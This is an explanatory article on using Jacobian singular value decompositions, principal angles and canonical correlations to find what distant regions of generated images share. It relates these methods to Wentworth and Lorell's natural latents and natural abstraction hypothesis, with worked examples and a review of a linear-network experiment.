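# Finding what distant parts of a generated image share: Jacobian and resampling tests of image networks

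## What is being looked for in an image generator, and with what tools?

An image generator is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. A network trained on photographs of faces can produce portraits of people who never existed. In a convincing portrait, the two eyes have the same colour and look in the same direction, although they are many pixels apart. However, the exact position of a lash on the left eye doesn't help predict where a lash sits on the right. The two eye regions share a few quantities, such as colour and gaze, and otherwise vary separately.

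Researchers have asked whether trained generators have this structure, and whether they can find the shared quantities without knowing in advance what they are. One method is to measure how strongly each part of the picture responds to small changes in the input numbers. Another is resampling, which means redrawing part of a picture at random, given the rest, and recording what stays the same. Much of the interest in the question comes from John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). They suspect that the quantities shared by distant parts of the world are roughly what people mean by concepts.

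The eyelash half of the example has some experimental support. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced the face generator StyleGAN. It classes the placement of hairs, stubble, freckles and skin pores as random detail, which can change without altering how people perceive the portrait. StyleGAN adds fresh random noise to every pixel position after each layer. When the researchers redrew only that noise, the fine detail changed while the composition and the person's identity stayed the same. This separation is partly due to the design, which gives the network a separate input for random detail.

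### How a generator makes a picture

A generator G turns an input z, called the latent vector, into an image x = G(z). In a face generator, z often has 512 entries, while a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has more than three million. Any role the individual entries of z play comes from training, since nobody assigns them a meaning.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other, a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator that estimates the probability that a given picture is a real photograph. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which proposed the method, compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator has no direct access to the photographs and learns only through its interaction with the discriminator, as the overview *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) explains. If the discriminator learns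 to detect mismatched eyes, training will therefore push the generator towards matching ones. After training, the generator alone turns a random latent vector into a picture in a single pass. Both networks must be differentiable for the training to work, and this also lets a researcher compute how the finished picture depends on the latent vector.

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps. Training adds Gaussian noise ε to each clean image x₀, giving xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where αₜ and σₜ determine how much image and how much noise remain at step t, and so set the noise level. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) describes a version in which αₜ = 1 and σₜ = t. A network called the denoiser learns to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. Its ideal output is the conditional expectation E[x₀ | xₜ], the average of all clean images that could have produced xₜ,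 weighted by their probability given xₜ.

To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise, which has as many numbers as the image, and applies the denoiser repeatedly as the noise level falls. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as solving a differential equation that turns noise into data. *Evolvable Conditional Diffusion* (2025) notes that diffusion models have shown advantages over GANs in many tasks. A GAN is easier to analyze, however, because it produces the whole image from one short vector in one pass.

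### The Jacobian and the singular value decomposition

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that tells how each output pixel moves when each input number changes slightly. Its entry in row i and column j is Jᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ, so there is one row per pixel value and one column per latent number. For a small change δ in the input,

G(z + δ) ≈ G(z) + Jδ.

A Jacobian with millions of rows is hard to read entry by entry. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, rewrites it as J = UΣVᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are mutually perpendicular directions in the input, the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are mutually perpendicular patterns in the output, and Σ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Since Jvₖ = σₖuₖ, a small step along vₖ adds the pattern uₖ to the picture, multiplied by σₖ.

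A case with two latent numbers and two pixels shows all the parts. Let x₁ be the brightness of a pixel in the left iris and x₂ that of a pixel in the right iris, and suppose that near some particular face

x₁ = 10z₁ + z₂,
x₂ = 10z₁ − z₂.

The Jacobian then has the rows (10, 1) and (10, −1). Its first input direction is v₁ = (1, 0), with output pattern u₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and σ₁ = 10√2, about 14.1. Changing z₁ brightens or darkens both irises together. The second input direction is v₂ = (0, 1), with output pattern u₂ = (1, −1)/√2 and σ₂ = √2, about 1.4. Changing z₂ by the same amount brightens one iris and darkens the other, each by a tenth as much.

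Neither singular value is zero, so this matrix has rank two. Its effective rank, the number of singular values above a stated threshold, is one if the threshold is 5. In trained networks, small singular values are seldom exactly zero, so the number of quantities one counts depends on the threshold. To compare two parts of a picture, one can form a region Jacobian for each by keeping only the rows for its pixels, then look for input directions to which both are sensitive.

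We can infer statistical dependence from derivatives only if we also know how the inputs vary. If z₁ and z₂ vary slightly and independently, with equal variance, the covariance matrix of the two pixels is proportional to JJᵀ, which here has the rows (101, 99) and (99, 101), so the correlation between the irises is 99/101, or about 0.98. The same Jacobian would give a different correlation if the latent numbers had a different distribution, and the Jacobian itself would change at a different face.

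### Information that matters far away

In Wentworth's account, an abstraction of some chunk of the world is the information about it that is still relevant far away, after noise in between has destroyed the rest. For example, a gear consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what a distant part of the gearbox will do. In a box of gas, collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until the only information useful for prediction is the conserved quantities, which are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box.

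The slides for the Topos Institute talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* connect this idea to the SVD. They list singular values of a covariance matrix that begin at 598,000 and continue with 121, 0.191 and 0.00103. The first is almost five thousand times the second, so nearly all of the covariance lies along a single direction.

The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from such cases. Wentworth divides it into three claims. The first is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that many different kinds of learner arrive at approximately the same summaries. Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because, if it is right, an AI system's concepts would be recognisable to people, and one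 could hope to translate between its concepts and ours.

People learn words easily, which is evidence for this idea. *Natural Latents*, a non-technical essay on the mathematics described below, uses the example of one-megabyte pictures, each eight million bits long. There are 2^(2^8000000) ways to sort all such pictures into those that contain a dog and those that do not, and learning an arbitrary one would take roughly 2^8000000 labelled examples. People need between one and five. They must therefore do nearly all the work before they hear the word, by noticing patterns that other people notice too. This shows that human learners agree on a short list of candidate concepts. It is weaker evidence about machines, because people have similar brains as well as a common world.

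Critics have questioned that last point. Concepts such as justice or humour may depend more on human instincts and history than on anything in the environment. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems with the same goals and identical cameras, except that one camera sees in colour and the other in black and white. If only the first system develops a concept of blue, few people would count that against the hypothesis, because the difference comes from the observations. But then its proponents need to specify which differences between learners it allows for, because otherwise no failure to converge could refute it.

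A single generator can provide evidence about the first claim, at least for the world as its training pictures show it, because we can check whether distant regions of an image depend on only a few common quantities. The second claim requires someone to look at those quantities and recognise them, and the third requires several generators.

### Natural latents

The natural latent makes the idea of "few common quantities" more exact. It is a variable that captures all the information the parts of a system share and nothing else. It is not necessarily related to the latent vector, which is a network's input and may contain any amount of unshared detail. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent by two conditions on a variable Λ and the parts X₁, …, Xₙ.

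Mediation requires the parts to be independent given Λ. For two parts, this means P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. Λ must therefore account for everything the parts have in common, which is the "all" in "all and only".

Redundancy requires that one can work out Λ from the parts separately, so that Λ contains only what they share and nothing private to one of them. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* illustrates a weak and a strong version of this condition with a die and a bucket. When one rolls a biased die 1,000 times, the rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them. Any 999 rolls give practically the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, but a single roll gives very little information about it. This is weak redundancy, in which one can recover the variable from all the parts but one. In strong redundancy, each part alone is enough. For example,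 if a bucket of water has settled to an even temperature, a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in it. Formally, strong redundancy requires that the conditional entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty that remains about Λ after one has seen only part Xᵢ, be at most some small number ε for every i.

Choosing larger parts often turns the weak form into the strong one. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 each give a reasonable estimate of the die's bias, so the bias is approximately a strong natural latent over the two halves. Sometimes, though, no natural latent exists. *Natural Latents* gives the example of three flips of a coin with unknown bias. Each flip is a single bit, so any variable that can be read off from the first flip would have to be, in effect, that flip. No variable qualifies, because the other two flips don't determine the first.

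The two-pixel example shows why a strong shared direction need not be a natural latent. Each iris pixel gives a good estimate of z₁, so redundancy holds approximately. But mediation fails because, once z₁ is fixed, z₂ still pushes one pixel up and the other down by the same amount, so the right pixel can be calculated exactly from the left. Suppose we replace z₂ with two independent numbers, a for the left eye and b for the right, so that x₁ = 10z₁ + a and x₂ = 10z₁ + b. The pixels are now independent given z₁. If all three numbers come from a standard normal distribution, either pixel alone determines z₁ to within about a tenth of its standard deviation. This second system has the same structure as the two eyes, which share one quantity but have separate lashes.

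A theorem about translation motivates these two conditions. Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain the connection between them by different hidden variables, each of which satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, exactly when hers is a natural latent. If hers is a natural latent, it can be determined from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, so it is part of what X₁ and X₂ share. Everything X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable, so his variable determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂, so it satisfies redundancy.

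The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met, and the paper calculates the error for one example. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias was equally likely initially, the second batch leaves on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. This guarantee requires the observers to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, which for an image means agreeing on the regions.

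It is unsettled how well the conditions fit everyday objects. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader pointed out that one cannot tell from any single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog, so "this is a dog" fails strong redundancy over atoms. The reply was that weak redundancy is too lenient, since one can remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. An intermediate condition might require, for instance, that most random samples of two per cent of the atoms suffice, but such a condition has contrived counterexamples, and the question remained open. Faces raise the same difficulty. One can tell the eye colour from a patch of either iris but not from a patch of cheek, so eye colour can be a natural latent over the two irises without being one over all the patches of the portrait.

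### Why images and not text

Most research on the insides of neural networks now deals with language models. Wentworth and Lorell chose image generators because they want to learn which patterns exist in the physical world, and they treat the network mainly as a record of those patterns. A statistical link between the part of a picture that shows a person and the part that shows a dog is more direct evidence about the world, for example about where dogs tend to stand, whereas it is complicated to work out how a link between the words "human" and "dog" relates to actual people and dogs. *The Plan*, Wentworth's yearly account of the research programme, still named images or video as the ideal training data in its 2025 update.

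Other interpretability researchers disputed the choice in online discussion. One objected that a picture is a messy grid of red, green and blue values showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle through one camera, whereas text is cleaner and already organised by the concepts people use. The word "chair", for example, leaves out the lighting, the viewpoint and the thousands of pixels. Another critic doubted that the choice of domain matters much at this stage, because the general laws of how networks learn are probably similar in both.

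Wentworth replied that the organising is what needs explaining. People have already sorted the world into categories such as chairs and dogs before they write about it, so a study that starts from text cannot show how such sorting comes about. This answers the first objection better than the second. If the aim is to understand how networks learn in general, text may serve as well as pictures, and language models have attracted far more work. But testing whether eye colour emerges as a shared quantity from pixels alone requires data in which nobody has already described it in words.

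## How can singular value decompositions show what two image regions share?

Two regions of a generated image share something, at least locally, if the same small changes to the latent vector alter both. We can find these changes by comparing the singular value decompositions of the two regions' Jacobians. If the latent changes are random and Gaussian, the comparison also gives a correlation between the regions and the amount of information they share.

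### From derivatives to covariance

Let J_A and J_B be the region Jacobians of two sets of pixels, A and B. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) uses these matrices to estimate how much an edit changes part of an image. The squared length of J_A n measures how much a small latent step n changes region A.

Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis*, explain how the SVD ranks these steps. The first right singular vector of J_A is the unit step that changes region A the most. The second is the unit step that changes it the most among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Together these vectors span the row space of J_A. To first order, a step perpendicular to that space leaves the region unchanged.

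Now add a random change δ to the latent vector, with independent Gaussian entries of mean zero and small variance s². The linear approximation gives

x_A ≈ G_A(z) + J_A δ,
x_B ≈ G_B(z) + J_B δ,

where G_A(z) and G_B(z) are the parts of the unperturbed image in the two regions. Since E[δδᵀ] = s²I, the covariance between the regions is

Cov(x_A, x_B) = E[J_A δδᵀ J_Bᵀ] = s² J_A J_Bᵀ.

With s² = 1, this matrix is J_A J_Bᵀ. Each entry is the dot product of two rows, one for a pixel in A and one for a pixel in B. It is positive if the random changes tend to brighten both pixels, negative if they tend to brighten one while darkening the other, and zero if the two pixels respond to perpendicular directions. If the latent numbers have a different covariance matrix C, the product becomes J_A C J_Bᵀ.

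The derivation depends on the linear approximation, which fails for larger changes. To test the approximation, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, take a step of a given length and compare the network's actual output with the output that the Jacobian predicts. They record the ratio of the two outputs' lengths and the cosine of the angle between the outputs. Both are close to 1 where the approximation is good.

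### The two-part test

Wentworth proposed a rough local version of the natural abstraction hypothesis that can be checked with these matrices. It predicts that nonadjacent regions of an image should depend strongly on the same few latent directions. The regions should also be locally independent given those directions, meaning that no other latent direction strongly affects both. He reported that a simple generative network basically passed, though he called the trial heuristic rather than a test of carefully derived predictions.

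The first part is a local form of redundancy, and the second is a local form of mediation. The regions must be nonadjacent because neighbouring patches share details that cross their border, such as a strand of hair, which are not relevant far away.

To check the second part, let the columns of the matrix W be the shared directions, which are perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying a latent change by I − WWᵀ removes its component along those directions, so the remaining covariance between the regions is J_A(I − WWᵀ)J_Bᵀ. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so the second part holds exactly when this matrix is zero.

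In practice the remaining covariance will only be close to zero, and one should judge its size against the variance that remains within each region. For the two iris pixels of the earlier example, z₂ contributes only −1 to a covariance of 99, but once z₁ is fixed, each pixel has a variance of only 1. The remaining correlation is therefore −1, and the pixels fail the second part of the test.

### Comparing two sets of input directions

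Principal angles compare whole subspaces, which is safer than comparing the two regions' singular vectors one by one. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the Jacobian can rotate their vectors into quite different ones, although the plane they span hardly moves.

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The angles come from the SVD of the small matrix V_AᵀV_B, where the columns of V_A and V_B are the right singular vectors of J_A and J_B. The singular values of this matrix are the cosines of the principal angles (*Lambda admissible subspaces of self adjoint matrices*, 2026). An angle of 0° means that the regions share an input direction exactly, and the number of zero angles equals the dimension of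 the subspaces' intersection (*Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces*, 2019). If all the angles are 90°, the regions share nothing to first order.

The other option is to take the SVD of J_A J_Bᵀ itself. Writing J_A = U_A Σ_A V_Aᵀ and J_B = U_B Σ_B V_Bᵀ gives

J_A J_Bᵀ = U_A Σ_A (V_AᵀV_B) Σ_B U_Bᵀ.

J_A J_Bᵀ multiplies the matrix of cosines by one region's strengths on each side, so a large singular value can come from close alignment or from great strength. Suppose each region is a single pixel. If both pixels have the row (10, 0), the product is 100 and the pixels respond to the same direction. If the rows are (100, 0) and (1, 10), the product is also 100, but the angle between them is about 84° and the correlation between the pixels is only 0.1.

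Canonical correlation analysis, a standard statistical method, removes the effect of strength. It finds the weighted sum of A's pixels and the weighted sum of B's pixels that correlate most highly, then the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The resulting correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the singular values of C_A^(−1/2) C_AB C_B^(−1/2), where C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices within the regions and C_AB is the covariance between them. For Gaussian variables they determine the mutual information, which is the amount by which knowledge of one region reduces uncertainty about the other. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), which applies the method to astronomical observations, gives the formula

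I = −½ Σᵢ log(1 − ρᵢ²),

and with logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits.

If the pixels have no noise of their own, the strengths cancel and the canonical correlations are exactly the cosines of the principal angles. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) describes the same identity for general subspaces. The identity holds here only because the latent numbers vary independently and with equal variance. If a latent number varied ten times as widely as the others, one would have to multiply its column by ten before computing the angles.

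Suppose instead that each pixel also has independent noise of variance τ². The cosine between two input directions then counts less if either direction is weak. Each direction with singular value σ receives a weight

w = σ / √(σ² + τ²),

and the canonical correlations are the singular values of D_A V_AᵀV_B D_B, where the diagonal matrices D_A and D_B hold these weights. A direction much stronger than the noise has a weight near 1, while one much weaker has a weight near σ/τ, which is close to zero. The noise thus works as a gradual threshold.

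### A worked example

Suppose a generator has three latent numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and its image has two regions, A and B, of two pixels each. The rows of J_A are (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0), and the rows of J_B are (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1). Increasing z₁ brightens all four pixels. Increasing z₂ brightens one pixel of A, darkens the other and doesn't change B. Increasing z₃ brightens one pixel of B, darkens the other and doesn't change A.

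A unit step in z₁ changes region A by (3, 3), which has length 3√2 (about 4.24). A unit step in z₂ changes it by (1, −1), which has length √2 (about 1.41). Because the two steps are perpendicular and so are the changes they produce, these lengths are the singular values of J_A. By the same reasoning, region B has singular values of 2√2 (about 2.83) for z₁ and about 1.41 for z₃.

The sensitive directions are z₁ and z₂ for A, and z₁ and z₃ for B. The matrix V_AᵀV_B therefore has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the principal angles are 0° and 90°. The 0° angle corresponds to z₁, the one direction the regions share.

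The covariance between the regions, J_A J_Bᵀ, leads to the same conclusion. Its first entry is 3×2 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 6, and the other three are also 6. Because all its entries are equal, the matrix has rank one. Its only nonzero singular value is 12, the product of 4.24 and 2.83. The corresponding output pattern in region A is (1, 1)/√2. Multiplying that pattern by J_Aᵀ gives a multiple of (1, 0, 0), which recovers z₁ as the shared direction.

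The second part of the test also holds. With z₁ fixed, the rows of J_A become (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and those of J_B become (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Every row of J_A is perpendicular to every row of J_B, so the remaining covariance is zero.

To calculate the shared information, let each latent number have variance 1 and add independent noise of variance 1 to each pixel. The noise leaves the covariance between the regions unchanged but adds to the variance within them:

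The matrix C_A = J_A J_Aᵀ + I has rows (11, 8) and (8, 11), and the matrix C_B = J_B J_Bᵀ + I has rows (6, 3) and (3, 6).

Along the pattern (1, 1)/√2, region A has a variance of 19, region B has a variance of 9, and their covariance is 12. The first canonical correlation is therefore 12/√(19 × 9), or about 0.918, and the second is zero. The information is

I = −½ log₂(1 − 144/171) ≈ 1.33 bits.

*Dynamical information synergy in biochemical signaling networks* (2023) gives an equivalent formula that uses determinants. The determinants are 57 for C_A, 27 for C_B and 243 for the covariance matrix of all four pixels, and ½ log₂(57 × 27 / 243) is again 1.33 bits. Region A alone carries 2.12 bits about z₁, and region B alone carries 1.58. The regions share less than either amount because each has its own noise.

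Adding a third pixel to region A, with the row (0, 0, 0.01), makes A respond very faintly to z₃, which previously affected only B. The covariance matrix gains the row (0.01, −0.01), so its exact rank rises from one to two, with singular values of 12 and about 0.014. The row space of J_A now fills all three dimensions and contains every direction B responds to, so both principal angles are zero and an exact count gives two shared directions instead of one.

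The new pixel adds only about 0.00005 bits of information to the original 1.33, and its canonical correlation with region B is about 0.008.

### Why rank and information need a noise level or a threshold

The small contribution of the faint pixel depends on the noise. If the same generator has less pixel noise, the contributions become:

| Variance of the pixel noise | Information from z₁ | Information added by the faint pixel |
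|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 bits | 0.00005 bits |
| 0.01 | 4.56 bits | 0.007 bits |
| 0.0001 | 7.88 bits | 0.50 bits |

As the noise approaches zero, both contributions grow without limit. Without noise, one could read both z₁ and z₃ from either region to infinitely many decimal places, even if the third pixel responds only faintly to z₃. *A New Approach to Lossy Network Compression* (2019) gives the simplest case, in which two Gaussian variables are always equal and their mutual information is infinite.

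Researchers who measured information inside neural networks ran into the same problem. The mutual information between a continuous input and a layer of a deterministic network is infinite, and *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that estimates of it mostly reflect geometry and the choice of estimator. Adding a little Gaussian noise to each neuron makes the information finite. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that noise with a standard deviation below 0.1 had little effect on the performance of a set of image classifiers.

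To compare image regions, one can add the noise in the calculation without changing the generator. The result depends only on the ratio between the pixel noise variance and the latent variance, so variances of 1 and 1 give the same result as two equally tiny ones. This ratio has to be chosen. A possible lower limit for the noise is the rounding error of an ordinary image file, which stores each colour value in 256 steps. A higher level would correspond to differences that people can see. Because the result in bits depends on this choice, it means little without the noise level.

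Rank has a similar problem, which is worse in a real generator than in the example. A patch of 64 by 64 colour pixels has 12,288 values, while the latent vector of a face generator often has 512. If every latent direction has even a tiny effect on the patch, the row space is the whole latent space. Any two such patches would then have 512 principal angles of zero, so they would appear to share everything.

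The usual solution is to keep only the singular vectors whose singular values exceed a threshold, then compute the angles between the subspaces they span. Lowering the threshold enlarges the subspaces, which can never increase the principal angles, a property that *Lambda admissible subspaces of self adjoint matrices* calls monotonicity. Two regions can therefore look more alike just because the threshold is lower. Some of the overlap is also due to chance, since two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional latent space have an average squared cosine of k/d. For d = 512, this is about 0.01 when k = 5 and about 0.1 when k = 50.

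Numerical precision alone gives too lenient a threshold. Wentworth's rule of thumb is to trust an SVD in double precision down to about one hundred-millionth of the largest singular value. The faint pixel's singular value is about a thousandth of the largest, so it would pass a threshold set by precision alone. Its derivative is not a rounding error, but it is too small to matter at the chosen noise level. Chen and colleagues divide the numerical rank by the number of dimensions. This helps when comparing networks of different sizes, but the ratio still depends on the threshold.

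Statisticians have developed stricter criteria for a related problem, in which several sets of measurements describe the same objects. In *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)*, Prothero, Jiang and colleagues (2022) treat each set as a low-rank signal plus random noise and use principal angles to test which parts of the signal several sets share. Their method also finds structure shared by only some of the sets. This would be necessary for a portrait, where the two irises share a colour that the lips don't, while all three regions share the lighting.

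An older method, Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE), splits each matrix into a joint component, whose row space is the same for every matrix, and an individual component perpendicular to it. Kouzelis and colleagues apply it to region Jacobians, with the joint rank set to 30 and the individual rank to 5 because those values gave the best local edits. That criterion is reasonable for an editing tool, but it does not establish that faces have 30 shared quantities. Prothero and colleagues object that JIVE offers no statistical justification for where it separates joint from individual structure. The significance tests in DIVAS do not carry over directly to Jacobians, because they assume independent random errors in the entries of each matrix, and a Jacobian computed from a trained network has no such sampling error. It is safer to report all the singular values and repeat the comparison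 at several thresholds.

### Computing the directions without forming the matrix

For a GAN with 512 latent numbers, the Jacobian of a 64 by 64 patch has about 6.3 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store. A diffusion model's Jacobian is harder to store. Kouzelis and colleagues differentiate a denoiser's output for a 256 by 256 pixel image with respect to the 32,768 numbers in the denoiser's narrowest layer, and the full Jacobian would have more than six billion entries.

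Fortunately, finding the largest singular values requires only products of the Jacobian with vectors, and automatic differentiation, the technique that computes derivatives when a network is trained, supplies these directly. Two kinds of product are necessary:

- The Jacobian-vector product Jv tells how the image changes for a step along v. It is the derivative of G(z + av) with respect to the single number a, at a = 0.
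- The vector-Jacobian product Jᵀu tells which latent changes would produce the pattern u. It is the gradient of the dot product u · G(z) with respect to z, with u held constant.

Setting all pixels outside region A to zero restricts either product to A. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by J_A and then by J_Aᵀ turns it towards the direction to which the region is most sensitive. For the J_A of the worked example, the vector (1, 1, 1) becomes (18, 2, 0) after one round and (324, 4, 0) after two, so the z₁ component soon dominates.

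Subspace iteration does this for k vectors at once and keeps them perpendicular, because otherwise they would all converge to the same direction. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, use a version of this algorithm. For two regions, with d latent numbers, it runs as follows:

```
for each region R in {A, B}:
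    V ← random d × k matrix with orthonormal columns
    repeat:
        U ← J_R V        # k Jacobian-vector products
        W ← J_Rᵀ U       # k vector-Jacobian products
        V, S ← left singular vectors and singular values of W
    until the span of V stops changing
    V_R ← V              # input directions
    σ_R ← √S             # singular values of J_R
    drop the directions whose σ_R is below the threshold

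cosines of the principal angles ← singular values of V_Aᵀ V_B

D_R ← diagonal matrix of σ_R / √(σ_R² + τ²), for R = A and B
ρ ← singular values of D_A V_Aᵀ V_B D_B
shared bits ← −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρ²)
```

Each product takes a small multiple of the compute needed to run the network once. With T rounds, the algorithm needs 2kT products per region, plus about dk² arithmetic operations per round to keep the vectors perpendicular. Five directions and twenty rounds would take 200 products, while building the denoiser's full Jacobian column by column would take 32,768. The error in the subspace shrinks in each round by a factor of about (σₖ₊₁/σₖ)², so the algorithm converges quickly if there is a clear gap after the kth singular value. Without one, it converges slowly and the effective rank is hard to decide.

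Memory use depends mostly on how many vectors one processes together. Haas and colleagues also give a sequential version, which finds a few directions, excludes them from the search and then finds the next few. It uses less memory but takes longer. Kouzelis and colleagues keep 50 directions per region and replace each region Jacobian with the much smaller matrix ΣVᵀ, which has 50 rows. Chen and colleagues estimate only five directions for the region they want to edit and five for the rest of the image, and they report that finding an editing direction takes 79 seconds. When one keeps only some of the directions, one can miss those that both regions share only weakly, so the calculated information is a lower bound for the linear-Gaussian model.

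A sparse SVD routine, designed for matrices too large to store, can also find the largest singular values of J_A J_Bᵀ directly, without the separate decompositions. It needs only two functions, one that computes J_A(J_Bᵀu) for a pattern u in region B and one that computes J_B(J_Aᵀu) for a pattern u in region A. Each call takes one Jacobian-vector product and one vector-Jacobian product. This is convenient for finding the strongest joint changes, but the singular values still depend on both alignment and strength, so calculating angles or information requires the region Jacobians.

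## What did the natural abstraction experiments find, from a toy system to a full-size generator?

Wentworth has reported four experiments, the last with Lorell, on whether distant parts of a system share only a few quantities. The clearest result came from a simulated network in which every relationship is linear. A test on image classifiers was inconclusive, a small generator of handwritten digits behaved roughly as he had predicted, and an image editor built on a full-size generator did not work well. He published singular values only for the linear network.

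### A linear network of 50,000 variables

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) announced a project to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment and represent them in a standard format. Wentworth had already run the first experiment, which *Computing Natural Abstractions* describes. For most large systems, calculating exactly which information about one part matters to a distant part is intractable, but if every variable is Gaussian and depends linearly on the others, it needs only standard matrix operations. Wentworth pictured such a system as a solid object whose pieces push elastically on their neighbours while heat jostles them at random.

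He built a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows in which each variable depends directly only on its "parents". He chose the links by placing 50,000 points on a plane and joining neighbouring points into triangles (a Delaunay triangulation). Most pairs of points in this network are many steps apart, just as most pairs of objects in physical space are far apart. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise, with weights drawn from a normal distribution with variance 2/3.

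If W is the matrix of weights and ε the vector of noise terms, the variables satisfy x = Wx + ε, and therefore

x = (I − W)⁻¹ε.

The matrix M = (I − W)⁻¹ is the Jacobian of the whole network with respect to its noise. The covariance between two neighbourhoods A and B is s²M_A M_Bᵀ, where s² is the variance of each noise term. This is the same formula as for two image regions, with 50,000 noise terms in place of the latent vector. It is exact here because the network is linear.

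Wentworth picked three neighbourhoods at random. The first two contained 109 and 129 variables. He then took the SVD of the covariance between neighbourhoods 1 and 2 (the source of the values in his Topos Institute slides) and of the covariance between neighbourhoods 1 and 3. The five largest singular values of each were:

| | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Relative to the largest | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 | Relative to the largest |
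|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₁ | 598,753 | 1 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| σ₂ | 122 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.08 |
| σ₃ | 0.19 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| σ₄ | 0.0010 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,239 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| σ₅ | 0.0002 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14.6 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

His cut-off of a hundred-millionth of the largest value leaves three values in each case. Wentworth himself gave at most seven nonzero values for neighbourhoods 1 and 2, at most eight for neighbourhoods 1 and 3, and probably about three for each pair. So three weighted sums of the 109 variables in neighbourhood 1 probably contain all its information relevant to either of the others.

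This count includes every value that stands out from rounding error, however little it matters. If we required a value to be at least a thousandth of the largest, one would remain for neighbourhoods 1 and 2, and two for neighbourhoods 1 and 3. To measure how much information the weaker values carry, we would need the canonical correlations, which depend on the covariance within each neighbourhood. Wentworth did not publish that covariance.

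Even a short summary could differ for each distant target, so Wentworth compared the patterns that the two decompositions had found in neighbourhood 1. The first two patterns were nearly the same in both, with correlations of around 0.996. Two unrelated patterns over 109 variables would typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. The next few correlations were also large, and the rest dropped to the level of noise. Two of the three summary variables were therefore practically the same whether the distant target was neighbourhood 2 or neighbourhood 3.

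The summary that the SVD found was much smaller than the neighbourhood's boundary. Wentworth checked this because the boundary variables always screen off the interior from the rest of the network and are the same for every distant target, so the SVD might merely have found them. When he enlarged a neighbourhood step by step around a fixed centre, the number of boundary variables grew but the number of summary variables stayed flat.

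All these figures come from single runs that he described as typical. Other runs gave summaries of two, four or five variables, and the number that matched also varied. The main failures occurred when the program happened to pick neighbourhoods that overlapped or were very close together. He did not say how many runs he made.

The size of the weights also matters. Consider a simple chain where each variable is w times the previous one plus noise. Over 20 steps, a signal shrinks to about a millionth of its size if w = 0.5 and is lost in the noise. If w = 1.5, it grows more than 3,000-fold and dominates everything downstream. Similarly, in Wentworth's network, no information survives over a distance when the weights are low, and a single pattern dominates the whole system when they are high. Both cases give a small summary for uninteresting reasons, so he chose weights at the boundary between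 them. He argued that a system that abstracts well there should do so at any weights.

Wentworth also tried Erdős–Rényi graphs, which link points at random regardless of distance, so any two points are only a few steps apart. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and matched across targets only some of the time. We would expect this if distance makes the summaries small. When a reader asked whether the result would hold in three dimensions, Wentworth had not tried it but expected it to work at least as well as on the random graphs.

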